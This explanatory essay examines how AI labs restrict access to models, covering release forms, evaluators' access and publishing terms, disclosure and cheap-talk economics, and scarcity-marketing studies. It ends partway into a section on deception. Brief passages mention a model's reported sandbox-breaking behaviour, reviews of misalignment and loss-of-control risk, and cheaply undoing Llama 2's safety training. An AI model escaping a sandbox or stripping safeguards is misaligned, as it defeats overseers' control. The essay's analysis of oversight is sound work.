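# Safety and Marketing in the Restricted Release of AI Models

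## What a lab controls when it announces a model few can test

AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sometimes announce a model but let only a few chosen organisations use it. The lab makes a capability claim, which is a statement about what the model can do, such as find unknown flaws in widely used software. It also gives a safety rationale, which is its reason for limiting the model to prevent harm, in this case the risk of misuse.

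A lab that restricts a model as too dangerous also decides who may check that claim. A security researcher who doubts that the model can break into computers would normally test it, but the restriction that keeps out criminals also keeps out the researcher. The lab also gains if people believe the claim, because it suggests to customers and investors that the lab has built something powerful. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

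A warning from a lab with this kind of interest may still be true, but it needs outside support, which is scarce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's summary in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

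### From closed models to public weights

How much an outsider can check depends on how the lab releases the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six forms of release. Two technical terms help explain these forms. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the lab's computers.

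| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the lab still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and some examples that the lab picks | Everything, including whether the public learns that the model exists |
| Staged | Successive sizes, features or groups of users, with time between steps to watch for harm | The pace, and whether the next step comes at all |
| Hosted | A website or app for typing requests and reading replies | Users, price, safeguards, monitoring, withdrawal |
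| API | Automated requests, sometimes with limited retraining | The same as for a hosted model, though outsiders can test more systematically |
| Downloadable | The weights | Whatever the lab holds back, such as the training data |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Almost nothing, once others hold copies |

A model that is closed to the public may still be in use inside the lab. Labs use AI agents internally, and in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, study the risk from those agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

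A lab decides separately whether to admit everyone or only approved users, a choice Solaiman calls gating. It can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download. Under restricted access, only chosen organisations may use a model, on terms the lab sets and usually through a gated API. Gating can fail because approved users can share passwords, or pass on the weights if they have them. In 2022, Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

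In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for hosting models. Information about a powerful tool is hard to ration, he says, because a user either knows too little to run the tool or knows enough to do anything with it. A hosted model avoids this problem by letting people use the tool without the information they would need to copy it. Shevlane calls this structured access. It relies on two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A lab can build them into the software or into a procedure such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. OpenAI's early rules for its language model GPT-3 are an example of use controls. The company allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged uses such as social media posts case by case. It could monitor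 for breaches and cut off offenders.

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its control over the model. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the lab can no longer monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. They cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A lab's test of the original model therefore gives little assurance about altered copies.

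Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having "no company involvement", and those of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a developer makes a model available) from access (whether people have the money, skill and equipment to use it). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, yet the paper estimates that running it locally took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000, not including the servers. A sceptic without funding may therefore find a model with public weights no easier to test than one offered through a paid API.

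Labs have used several of these forms since 2019:

- 2019: OpenAI releases the language model GPT-2 in stages.
- 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 to approved users through an API.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which Quartz (2026) describes as an unreleased model.
- June 2026: Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
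- June 2026: Anthropic withdraws its Mythos-class models after a US export control order, the subject of iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 broadly and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users.

### Users, price, timing and safeguards

A lab keeps the most control when it releases a model through a gated API. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose the partner organisations and charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Price affects testing as well as revenue, because a careful evaluation can take many requests.

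A lab also controls when it releases a model. iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned wide access to Mythos for February 2026 but held it back four months to build protections. If that is right, the delay cost Anthropic four months of sales. But outsiders have only Amodei's word for the original date, and a lab that was short of computing capacity or still fixing its product could give the same explanation.

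Safeguards that limit misuse also change what the public can measure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model but differ in how strictly they block cybersecurity and biology requests. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from a different model, Opus 4.8. A member of the public who used Fable to test the claimed hacking ability would therefore be grading Opus 4.8 on the requests that matter for the test. Solaiman and colleagues warned of a similar problem in 2025, when they wrote that filters layered on top of a model can distort users' impression of its performance.

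The state can limit a lab's control. The June export order overrode Anthropic's plans for its customers, and the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved, according to the notices collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### System cards, safety frameworks and evaluators

People without access have to rely on what the lab publishes, mainly the system card, in which the lab reports its own tests of the model. The card for Mythos Preview contains the evaluation methods, capability results and safety testing. Even in a long and candid card, the lab chooses which tests to run and what to compare the results with. For its headline figure on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic built a benchmark from 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities and reported that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for the company's own Opus 5.5 with safeguards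 disabled. Few outsiders can repeat either measurement. Anthropic also reported that a security firm, which it did not name, had compared the model favourably with rival models.

A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, an internal team usually assesses both the model's capabilities and the mitigations. In principle this ties a restriction to a rule that the lab wrote before it knew the result, but the lab also judges whether the model has met the rule. Toh and Jain call this arrangement fast but lacking in independent verification.

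A lab's judgement of whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can be imprecise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold, but complained that nobody could tell what result would have reached it. METR, which had inside access, also differed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

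METR is an independent evaluator, a body outside the lab that tests a model, usually with access the lab grants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for such a body to have expertise in assessing advanced models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free tokens, which it also uses for research. A lab that disliked METR's findings could withhold that access and those tokens. Labs also pick their evaluators, which worried experts quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

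A lab can also control what outside testers publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. They had informally agreed that the review would look only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight. Anthropic could similarly have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing.

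In October 2026 Anthropic announced publishing terms for evaluators that depend on how much access they have. Evaluators on narrow assignments, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval before they publish. Evaluators with more information may publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. METR has these broader publishing rights, and six of its staff now work with Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal systems. Customer data and the design of the models remain off limits.

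A lab that gives up its veto can still keep the evidence private. METR was free to share the top-level conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but falls well short of being able to check the evidence themselves.

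### Three questions in one dispute

McCandlish's defence gives both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same act. This is common, and it is one reason people arguing about restricted models tend to confuse three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the restriction reduces it, and why the lab chose the restriction. Each needs its own evidence. Tests of the model help assess the danger. Whether the restriction helps depends largely on outside conditions, such as whether attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. The lab's reasons are the hardest to establish, because so much of the evidence is the lab's own account. Amodei, for example, has said that he does not see distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) as a serious commercial threat, and that he worries about copies that inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Limits on access would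 hinder such copying whichever concern mattered more to him.

A small case from 2019 suggests that a restriction can be ineffective without being a publicity stunt. Researchers at Microsoft had built a chatbot, DialoGPT, and worried that its replies were often "unethical, biased or offensive". They published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. According to Shevlane, users could find substitute code online and get the full chatbot running. So the hazard was real, if modest, and the restriction did little to reduce it. Nothing in Shevlane's account suggests that the researchers were promoting a product, and they were giving the model away.

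Restricting access to a model can reduce misuse even when the lab also has commercial reasons for doing it. OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that others would use an open copy to mass-produce disinformation. The API still allowed OpenAI to block spammers.

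## What theory and experiments say about the incentive to warn and withhold

Nobody outside a lab can observe its motives directly. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer and cares what the buyer believes. Their theories identify the conditions that make a warning informative, and outsiders can sometimes check those conditions even when they can't check the AI model. The theories can't explain why a particular lab restricted a particular model.

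### Why silence normally looks bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that when sellers can prove their product's quality at no cost, and may stay silent but cannot forge the proof, all but the worst will disclose it. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50, and any seller with a better product would gain by proving it. Once those sellers disclose, the silent ones average 25, so everyone above 25 discloses too. The average of the silent then drops to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes this as a "worst-case" inference,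 in which rational consumers assume that a firm hiding its quality has the lowest quality possible.

Sceptics of restricted AI models often argue that if a model could really break into well-defended computers, the lab would prove it, so the lack of proof suggests that it can't. This argument is sound when proof exists and the lab loses nothing by providing it, but a lab may be able to dispute both conditions.

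*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that every seller has proof of its quality. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller has bad evidence or none, so unravelling stops partway. If half the sellers have no proof, those with evidence of a quality below about 41, on the same scale of 0 to 100, stay silent. The silent group then consists of the sellers without proof, who average 50, and those hiding evidence, who average about 21. Buyers value the whole group at about 41, which is more than the sellers hiding evidence are worth.

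A lab may have no decisive evidence to publish if its own risk threshold is vague, as thezvi found Anthropic's second biology threshold to be. But a lab can also exploit outsiders' ignorance of what evidence it holds. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Readers who see only the best of 27 results will overrate the model unless they know about the other 26.

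The other condition is that proof costs nothing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) adds a cost of disclosing, such as the loss of a secret to competitors. If proof costs 10 points on the same scale, sellers below 20 stay silent. They average 10, which is also what a seller at exactly 20 would have left after paying for proof, so that seller gains nothing by disclosing. A higher cost keeps more sellers silent, so a buyer can infer less from silence. At a cost of 25, for example, everyone below 50 stays silent.

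*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) names two such costs for an AI lab. Published material may help people misuse a model, and it may give away trade secrets. Unlike the fixed cost in Verrecchia's model, the first cost rises with the ability that the lab wants to prove. Proof that a weak model can hack is fairly harmless, but the most convincing proof for a strong one would be a set of working attacks on software that nobody has fixed.

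In a variant of the example, labs can prove a model's strength for free if it is below 80 but cannot prove it if it is above 80. Labs with models above 80 now stay silent, but so do labs with models below about 43, and buyers value each silent lab's model at about 43. They therefore underrate the strongest models and overrate the weakest. A lab with a mediocre model can give the same excuse for its silence as a lab with an alarming one, and outsiders cannot tell which is which.

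Labs can reduce the risk of disclosing evidence. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a ladder of disclosure, on which a lab can share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who try to repeat the result. The lab can also state now that a restriction exists and why, and release the material once the risk has fallen. For software flaws, the risk falls quickly after a repair, and some of the evidence then comes from other companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), for example, compares partner firms' disclosures of vulnerabilities before and after they received Mythos Preview. A lab that refuses both vetted replication and later publication cannot justify this by safety alone and has to rely on commercial secrecy, which may be a fair reason.

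A lab can also stop others from supplying the proof. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time linked the decision to benchmarking. Cohere, another developer, explicitly restricts benchmarking in its terms. *Silent Updates* found a broader pattern of providers publishing a good deal about their models while using contracts to limit outside evaluation. Where such terms apply, the lab has helped to cause any lack of independent results, so that lack is weak evidence about the model.

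### What a warning is worth when talk is free

Many warnings come with no proof. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot verify, which economists call cheap talk. They found that cheap talk can still inform the listener, but only roughly, and that it conveys less as their interests diverge.

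Suppose a model's danger lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants precautions that match the true figure. The lab wants precautions 10 points stricter than that, perhaps because they would burden its rivals more. If the regulator believed exact figures, the lab would add 10 to each, so the regulator doesn't believe them. The lab can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for anything above. The regulator answers with precautions at the midpoint of each range, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A lab whose model sits exactly at 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. Labs with models below 30 prefer 15 and those with models above 30 prefer 65, so they have no reason to misreport either.

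If the lab wants precautions 25 or more points too strict, even this fails and the regulator learns nothing. The same happens when a lab wants its audience to think the model is as powerful as possible, whatever the truth. Listeners then do best to ignore the warning, which economists call a babbling equilibrium.

But a public warning reaches several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can keep a speaker honest. Suppose a lab gains 3 when investors believe its model is dangerous, because they take danger as a sign of power. Regulators who believe the model is dangerous impose checks. These cost the lab 1 if the model is dangerous, since it would have needed most of them anyway, but 5 if the model is harmless and could have gone on sale at once. The lab therefore gains from a believed warning only if the model is dangerous.

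In private, this lab would always tell investors that its model is dangerous and regulators that it is not, so both would ignore it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. If the model is dangerous, the lab gains 2 by saying so (3 from investors, minus 1 from regulators). If the model is harmless, a false alarm would lose the lab 2 (3 minus 5). The lab therefore tells the truth in public, and both audiences can believe it.

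The result changes if regulators' checks lower the payoff of a lab with a harmless model by only 2. The lab then gains from a false alarm, and the public warning becomes worthless. Farrell and Gibbons also found cases in which adding a second audience prevents honest communication. For example, a lab might tell a regulator in private about a serious weakness in its safeguards but keep quiet if its investors were listening. Addressing regulators and investors together is therefore little evidence that a lab's warning is honest. Its credibility depends on how much a false alarm would harm the lab. The export control order of June 2026 at least shows that governments can impose heavy burdens.

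All this assumes that the lab dislikes the regulator's response. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, describes what happens when a firm welcomes it. Baptists argued publicly for bans on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported the bans because they profited when their legal competitors had to close for the day. In AI, the people worried about catastrophe would be the Baptists, and a large lab that can afford the paperwork might be the bootlegger.

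*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that big technology companies' calls for regulation can "convert public fears into private moats". In 2023 the chief executives of Google and OpenAI asked for more government regulation of AI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that such regulation could entrench the two companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and weighs more heavily on small firms and newcomers.

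Some evidence in the same paper fits the theory poorly. Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them. A company that wanted to burden rival model-makers would be unlikely to ask for this, so the firms here seem to have wanted lighter regulation more than a barrier to entry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulatory capture need not be corrupt, and that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage without seeking new ones.

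Yandle's story explains why a rule gains support, not whether the rule is good. The bootleggers' profits did not prove the Baptists wrong about drink. But where a lab would profit from the regulation its warning encourages, the discipline that Farrell and Gibbons describe weakens, and the warning needs support beyond the lab's word.

### Withholding as a costly signal

A lab that restricts a model gives up sales, at least for a while, and Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when such a sacrifice is convincing. In its model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but employers cannot tell which are which. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in effort or money, and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the education, because it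 would cost them 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1. More productive workers will, because they get the same raise at a cost of 0.75. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their education, even if the workers learned nothing from it.

The signal works because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, it wouldn't separate the groups, however high the cost. Likewise, a costly restriction signals that a model is dangerous only if the restriction would cost more for a lab whose model is harmless.

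A lab may often lose less by withholding a dangerous model than by withholding a harmless one. It loses sales in both cases, but withholding the dangerous model also avoids lawsuits, public anger and perhaps government intervention. Several ordinary circumstances could shrink this difference. A lab that is short of computing capacity or still fixing its product gives up little by waiting, and one that charges its few approved customers a high price may recover part of the lost revenue, with publicity perhaps bringing in the rest.

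*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models what happens when a signal takes less effort to send, using the example of a professor who recommends a student to an employer. When a strong letter takes the professor 4 units of effort, the employer takes letters into account two-thirds of the time. When an AI assistant cuts the effort to 1 unit, the employer does so only one-sixth of the time. The employer hires students less often, and the professor is worse off too, because the professor cannot promise not to use the assistant. Labs could similarly weaken their own warnings. If "too dangerous to release" becomes easy to say, a lab with a truly dangerous model will find it harder to convince anyone.

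CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it later backed down. A sender can "tie hands" by making a public commitment. For example, a lab that announces in advance the condition for ending a restriction risks embarrassment if it later ignores that condition. Saying only that it will release the model when the model is safe commits the lab to much less.

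A restricted release is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous when labs rarely restrict harmless models. In an invented example, 30 of 100 new models are dangerous, so a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous before any announcement. Labs restrict 90% of the dangerous models (27). If they also restrict 60% of the 70 harmless ones (42), a restricted model has a 39% chance of being dangerous (27 of 69). If they restrict only 10% of the harmless ones (7), the chance is 79% (27 of 34).

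| Share of harmless models that labs restrict | Belief in danger after a restriction | Belief in danger after a normal release |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the last row, labs restrict harmless models just as often as dangerous ones, so the reader learns nothing from the announcement, and the belief that the model is dangerous stays at 0.3. The objection "they would claim that anyway" is therefore a reason to ignore the announcement, but not a reason to think the model is safe. A restriction should lower the belief in danger only if labs restrict harmless models more often than dangerous ones, which might happen if labs with dangerous models feared regulators and kept quiet.

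Two people can accept this arithmetic and still disagree sharply about a real case, because nobody has measured the rate in the first column. Measuring it would require knowing which restricted models were harmless, and that is usually what people disagree about. Circumstances such as a shortage of capacity or an upcoming share sale can only suggest whether the rate is high or low.

Outside evidence can change beliefs about a model's danger more than the restriction itself does. Suppose an independent test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and the lab's decision to restrict doesn't affect the result. In the case where labs restrict 60% of harmless models, a positive test raises the probability that a restricted model is dangerous from 0.39 to 0.84, while a negative test lowers it to about 0.12.

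### Certifiers, and models of the labs themselves

An independent test informs the public only if the tester publishes what it finds. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a single certifier who can measure quality perfectly, charges a fee, and decides in advance what to reveal. Buyers assume the worst of any product without a certificate. If quality ranges from 0 to 100 and averages 50, the certifier can charge every seller 50 and announce only that it has tested the product. Buyers learn nothing about quality from this, so they value every certified product at 50. Sellers still pay the fee because buyers would value their products at 0 without the certificate, and the certifier keeps all the profit. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, since sellers of good products would pay for a more informative certificate.

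METR charges no such fee, but control over what becomes public matters for any evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside labs, describes a range from publishing nothing to detailed or continuous public reporting. Labs may be more willing to host a review if nothing is published, but outsiders then cannot judge its scope or conclusions, and the lab faces no public pressure to fix what the evaluators found. Under one compromise, the lab has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Lizzeri's model suggests that if the evaluators could not have published a bad result, outsiders learn almost nothing about the AI model from the news that a review took place.

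Researchers have simulated what happens when evaluators depend on revenue from the labs they test, but the findings so far are largely inconclusive. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, market concentration rose slightly when simulated companies followed simple rules, though the increase could easily be due to chance. It fell when a language model made the companies' decisions.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab's choices directly, as a contest between an attacker, a defender, and a lab whose release policy sets the abilities of the other two. Software companies used to protect users partly through the timing of their disclosures, but a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and users who have not installed it remain exposed. The paper argues that AI removes the protection of timing, leaving the defender a head start only while it has the newest model and the attacker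 is still a generation behind.

This gives a lab a coherent safety reason to restrict access even to a model that is not uniquely dangerous, provided that defenders get it first and use the time to make repairs. That reason holds only until attackers have an equally good model from another source, which ends the defenders' head start. A lab that keeps its restriction after that needs a different justification. This contest leaves out investors and the press, so it cannot show how far publicity might tempt a lab to restrict a model for longer than defenders need.

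*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The firms bargain over the fee, decide how much to invest in making the model safer, and then compete. The provider can also invest in safety. The paper assumes that only the customer firms bear the costs of safety failures, while the provider has no liability for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation. The provider therefore cares about safety only as far as its customers will pay for it.

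That assumption also matters for warnings. A lab that faced neither liability nor loss of reputation could exaggerate a danger freely, and its warnings would be cheap talk. Real labs have reputations and can be sued, so their warnings are probably more credible than that. How much more credible depends on whether anyone can later show that a warning was false.

### Whether scarcity sells

The suspicion that labs warn in order to sell rests on the belief that people want a product more when they cannot have it. In the classic experiment on this effect, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975, *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*) showed 146 female students at the University of North Carolina a glass jar with either two or ten chocolate chip cookies and asked them to taste and rate one. For some students, a second experimenter came in and swapped the jar for a fuller or emptier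 one, explaining either that his own participants had eaten more or fewer cookies than he expected, or that there had been a mix-up.

The students rated their wish to eat more cookies on a nine-point scale, where 1 was the strongest. Those who saw ten cookies throughout averaged about 5.6, and those who saw two throughout averaged 4.2. The average was 3.5 when ten became two by accident and 2.6 when ten became two because others had eaten them. So scarcity made the cookies more desirable, a sudden loss of supply did so more, and popularity added to the effect. Calculated from the paper's test statistic and group sizes, the difference between seeing two cookies throughout and seeing ten is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

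Some of the other results were weaker. Students did not think the scarce cookies tasted better, and they put a significantly higher price on them only when the supply had shrunk, not when the cookies had been scarce from the start. In a second experiment with 68 women, several of the differences were no longer statistically significant. The thirteen participants who guessed the purpose of the study rated the scarce cookies lowest. That group is too small to support a conclusion, but the reversal is a reason for caution in applying these results to AI, where many observers already suspect a sales tactic.

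Worchel and colleagues also noted that most earlier studies had limited people's access to something without reducing the supply, and often found no effect. They suggested that limited access might work less well because nothing appears to be running out. A restricted AI model is much closer to limited access, since software does not run out, though the computers that run it can.

Later reviews of the research found much smaller effects than the cookie experiment. Lynn (1991) combined the early studies and found a correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value, so scarcity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how people valued things. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, pooled 416 effects from 131 studies. Scarcity raised people's stated intention to buy by 0.31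 standard deviations, based on 193 effects and 22,655 participants. An effect of that size gives a randomly chosen person who saw a scarcity message about a 59% chance of reporting a stronger intention to buy than a randomly chosen person who did not.

Barton and colleagues calculated that it would take 20,400 unpublished studies with null results to make the effect on buying intentions statistically insignificant. This makes an effect of zero unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against an inflated average, which can arise if journals prefer striking results.

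The effect also varies widely between products. The table shows the effect on buying intentions, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals, of scarcity caused by the seller limiting supply and scarcity caused by high demand.

| Type of product | Seller limits supply | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.51) | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) |
| Bought for pleasure | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.75) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) |
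| Bought for practical use | -0.02 (-0.27 to 0.22) | 0.41 (0.28 to 0.55) |
| High-involvement purchases | 0.50 (0.26 to 0.73) | 0.08 (-0.24 to 0.40) |

These experiments tested consumers, so any application to companies is a guess. A bank that buys a model to find flaws in its software wants a practical tool, and limited supply had no effect on average for practical products. However, that estimate rests on only ten effects, and its interval includes a modest benefit. The bank's purchase would also be high-involvement, meaning that the buyer thinks about it carefully, and limited supply had one of its stronger effects on such purchases. These two results suggest different answers for the bank, and the research doesn't show which applies.

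Barton and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the effects of excess demand and restricted supply, but another review, *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, found that excess demand increased the likelihood of purchase more. It also found that scarcity had stronger effects for durable luxury goods and for products that send a social signal. Corporate security software doesn't obviously fit either category, though being one of a lab's chosen partners might carry some prestige.

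Companies also tend to try expensive software before they commit to it. A partner with access can measure how many real flaws the model finds, so it has less need to infer quality from exclusivity. Scarcity seems more likely to influence people without access, such as firms hoping to be admitted, journalists and small investors. For them, the relevant findings may be that scarcity raised perceived quality by 0.47 standard deviations and perceived exclusivity by 0.52. But people who believe a product is good may still not buy it, and none of this research measured what people would pay for shares in the company that makes it.

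### Whether warnings sell

A model that its maker calls dangerous is scarce for a different reason than a limited edition is. Psychologists have a separate explanation, called reactance, for the appeal of forbidden things. People who feel that someone has taken away a choice want it back. According to Barton and colleagues, reactance best explains the appeal of scarce things when the scarcity comes from a regulation or other outside constraint rather than from ordinary supply and demand.

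Some studies of warning labels suggest that a warning can make a product more appealing. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, Bushman and Stack (1996) found that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes, while labels that only described the content did not. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) found that adding a health warning to an advertisement could increase sales if some time passed before people bought or used the product. They proposed that a warning makes the advertiser seem trustworthy, and that this impression lasts while the side effect comes to feel remote.

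A lab that volunteers bad news about its own model might benefit in the same way. But the warnings in the television and medicine studies concerned harm to the person who watched the programme or took the product. When a lab warns that its model can find unknown flaws in software, the harm would fall mostly on other people, and the dangerous ability is what a security team wants to buy. The lab could therefore profit from the warning even without reactance, simply because customers believed the claim about capability.

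Dramatic warnings about AI left people just as ready to worry about its present problems, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The study tested whether such warnings have the effect alleged by critics who sometimes accuse labs of talking about human extinction to draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, and varied how they presented the risks of AI. In Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, people consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

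This is good evidence against one form of the marketing charge, at least as it concerns ordinary readers. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments did not test whether such warnings change what legislators spend their time on, or whether reading about catastrophic AI makes people think more highly of the companies that build it.

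Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and reported that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement. The team works for advocacy and campaign organisations with an interest in finding messages that mobilise people. The study also measured concern, not buying. If the finding holds, a lab that wanted to alarm the public would do better to warn about hacked hospitals than about the end of humanity. But a lab would also naturally give that warning about a model whose main risk is hacking, so its choice of message is weak evidence of its motive.

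None of these experiments told people that a company was holding back an AI model because it was too dangerous to release. Such an experiment may exist, but it is not part of the established literature on scarcity or AI risk. It would not be hard to design. Researchers could show corporate buyers the same demonstration of a model and tell one group that anyone can buy it, another that the lab is short of computing capacity, and a third that the lab considers it too dangerous for general release. If the third group offered to pay more than the second, the warning itself would be raising the price buyers would accept. Asking each group how capable it thought the model was would show whether buyers wanted the model more because it was forbidden or because they took the lab's warning as evidence that it was powerful.

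## When promotion becomes deception, and seven tests of a safety rationale

A lab can profit from a warning without deceiving anyone. A locksmith who warns a town that burglars have learned to open a common lock will sell more locks, but if the warning is true, the town benefits too. Whether a warning deceives depends on what the lab leads people to believe and what it knows at the time. A lab may restrict a model out of real fear and then promote the restriction with invented results. Restricting a model purely for publicity may still keep it away from criminals.

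### False statements, implications and omissions

The simplest deception is a false statement, such as a claim that a model found 1,000 software flaws when it found 100. But a lab that makes such a claim may be careless rather than dishonest, because people who build a model can sincerely overrate it. Outsiders can sometimes check the number, but they can rarely tell whether the lab believed it.

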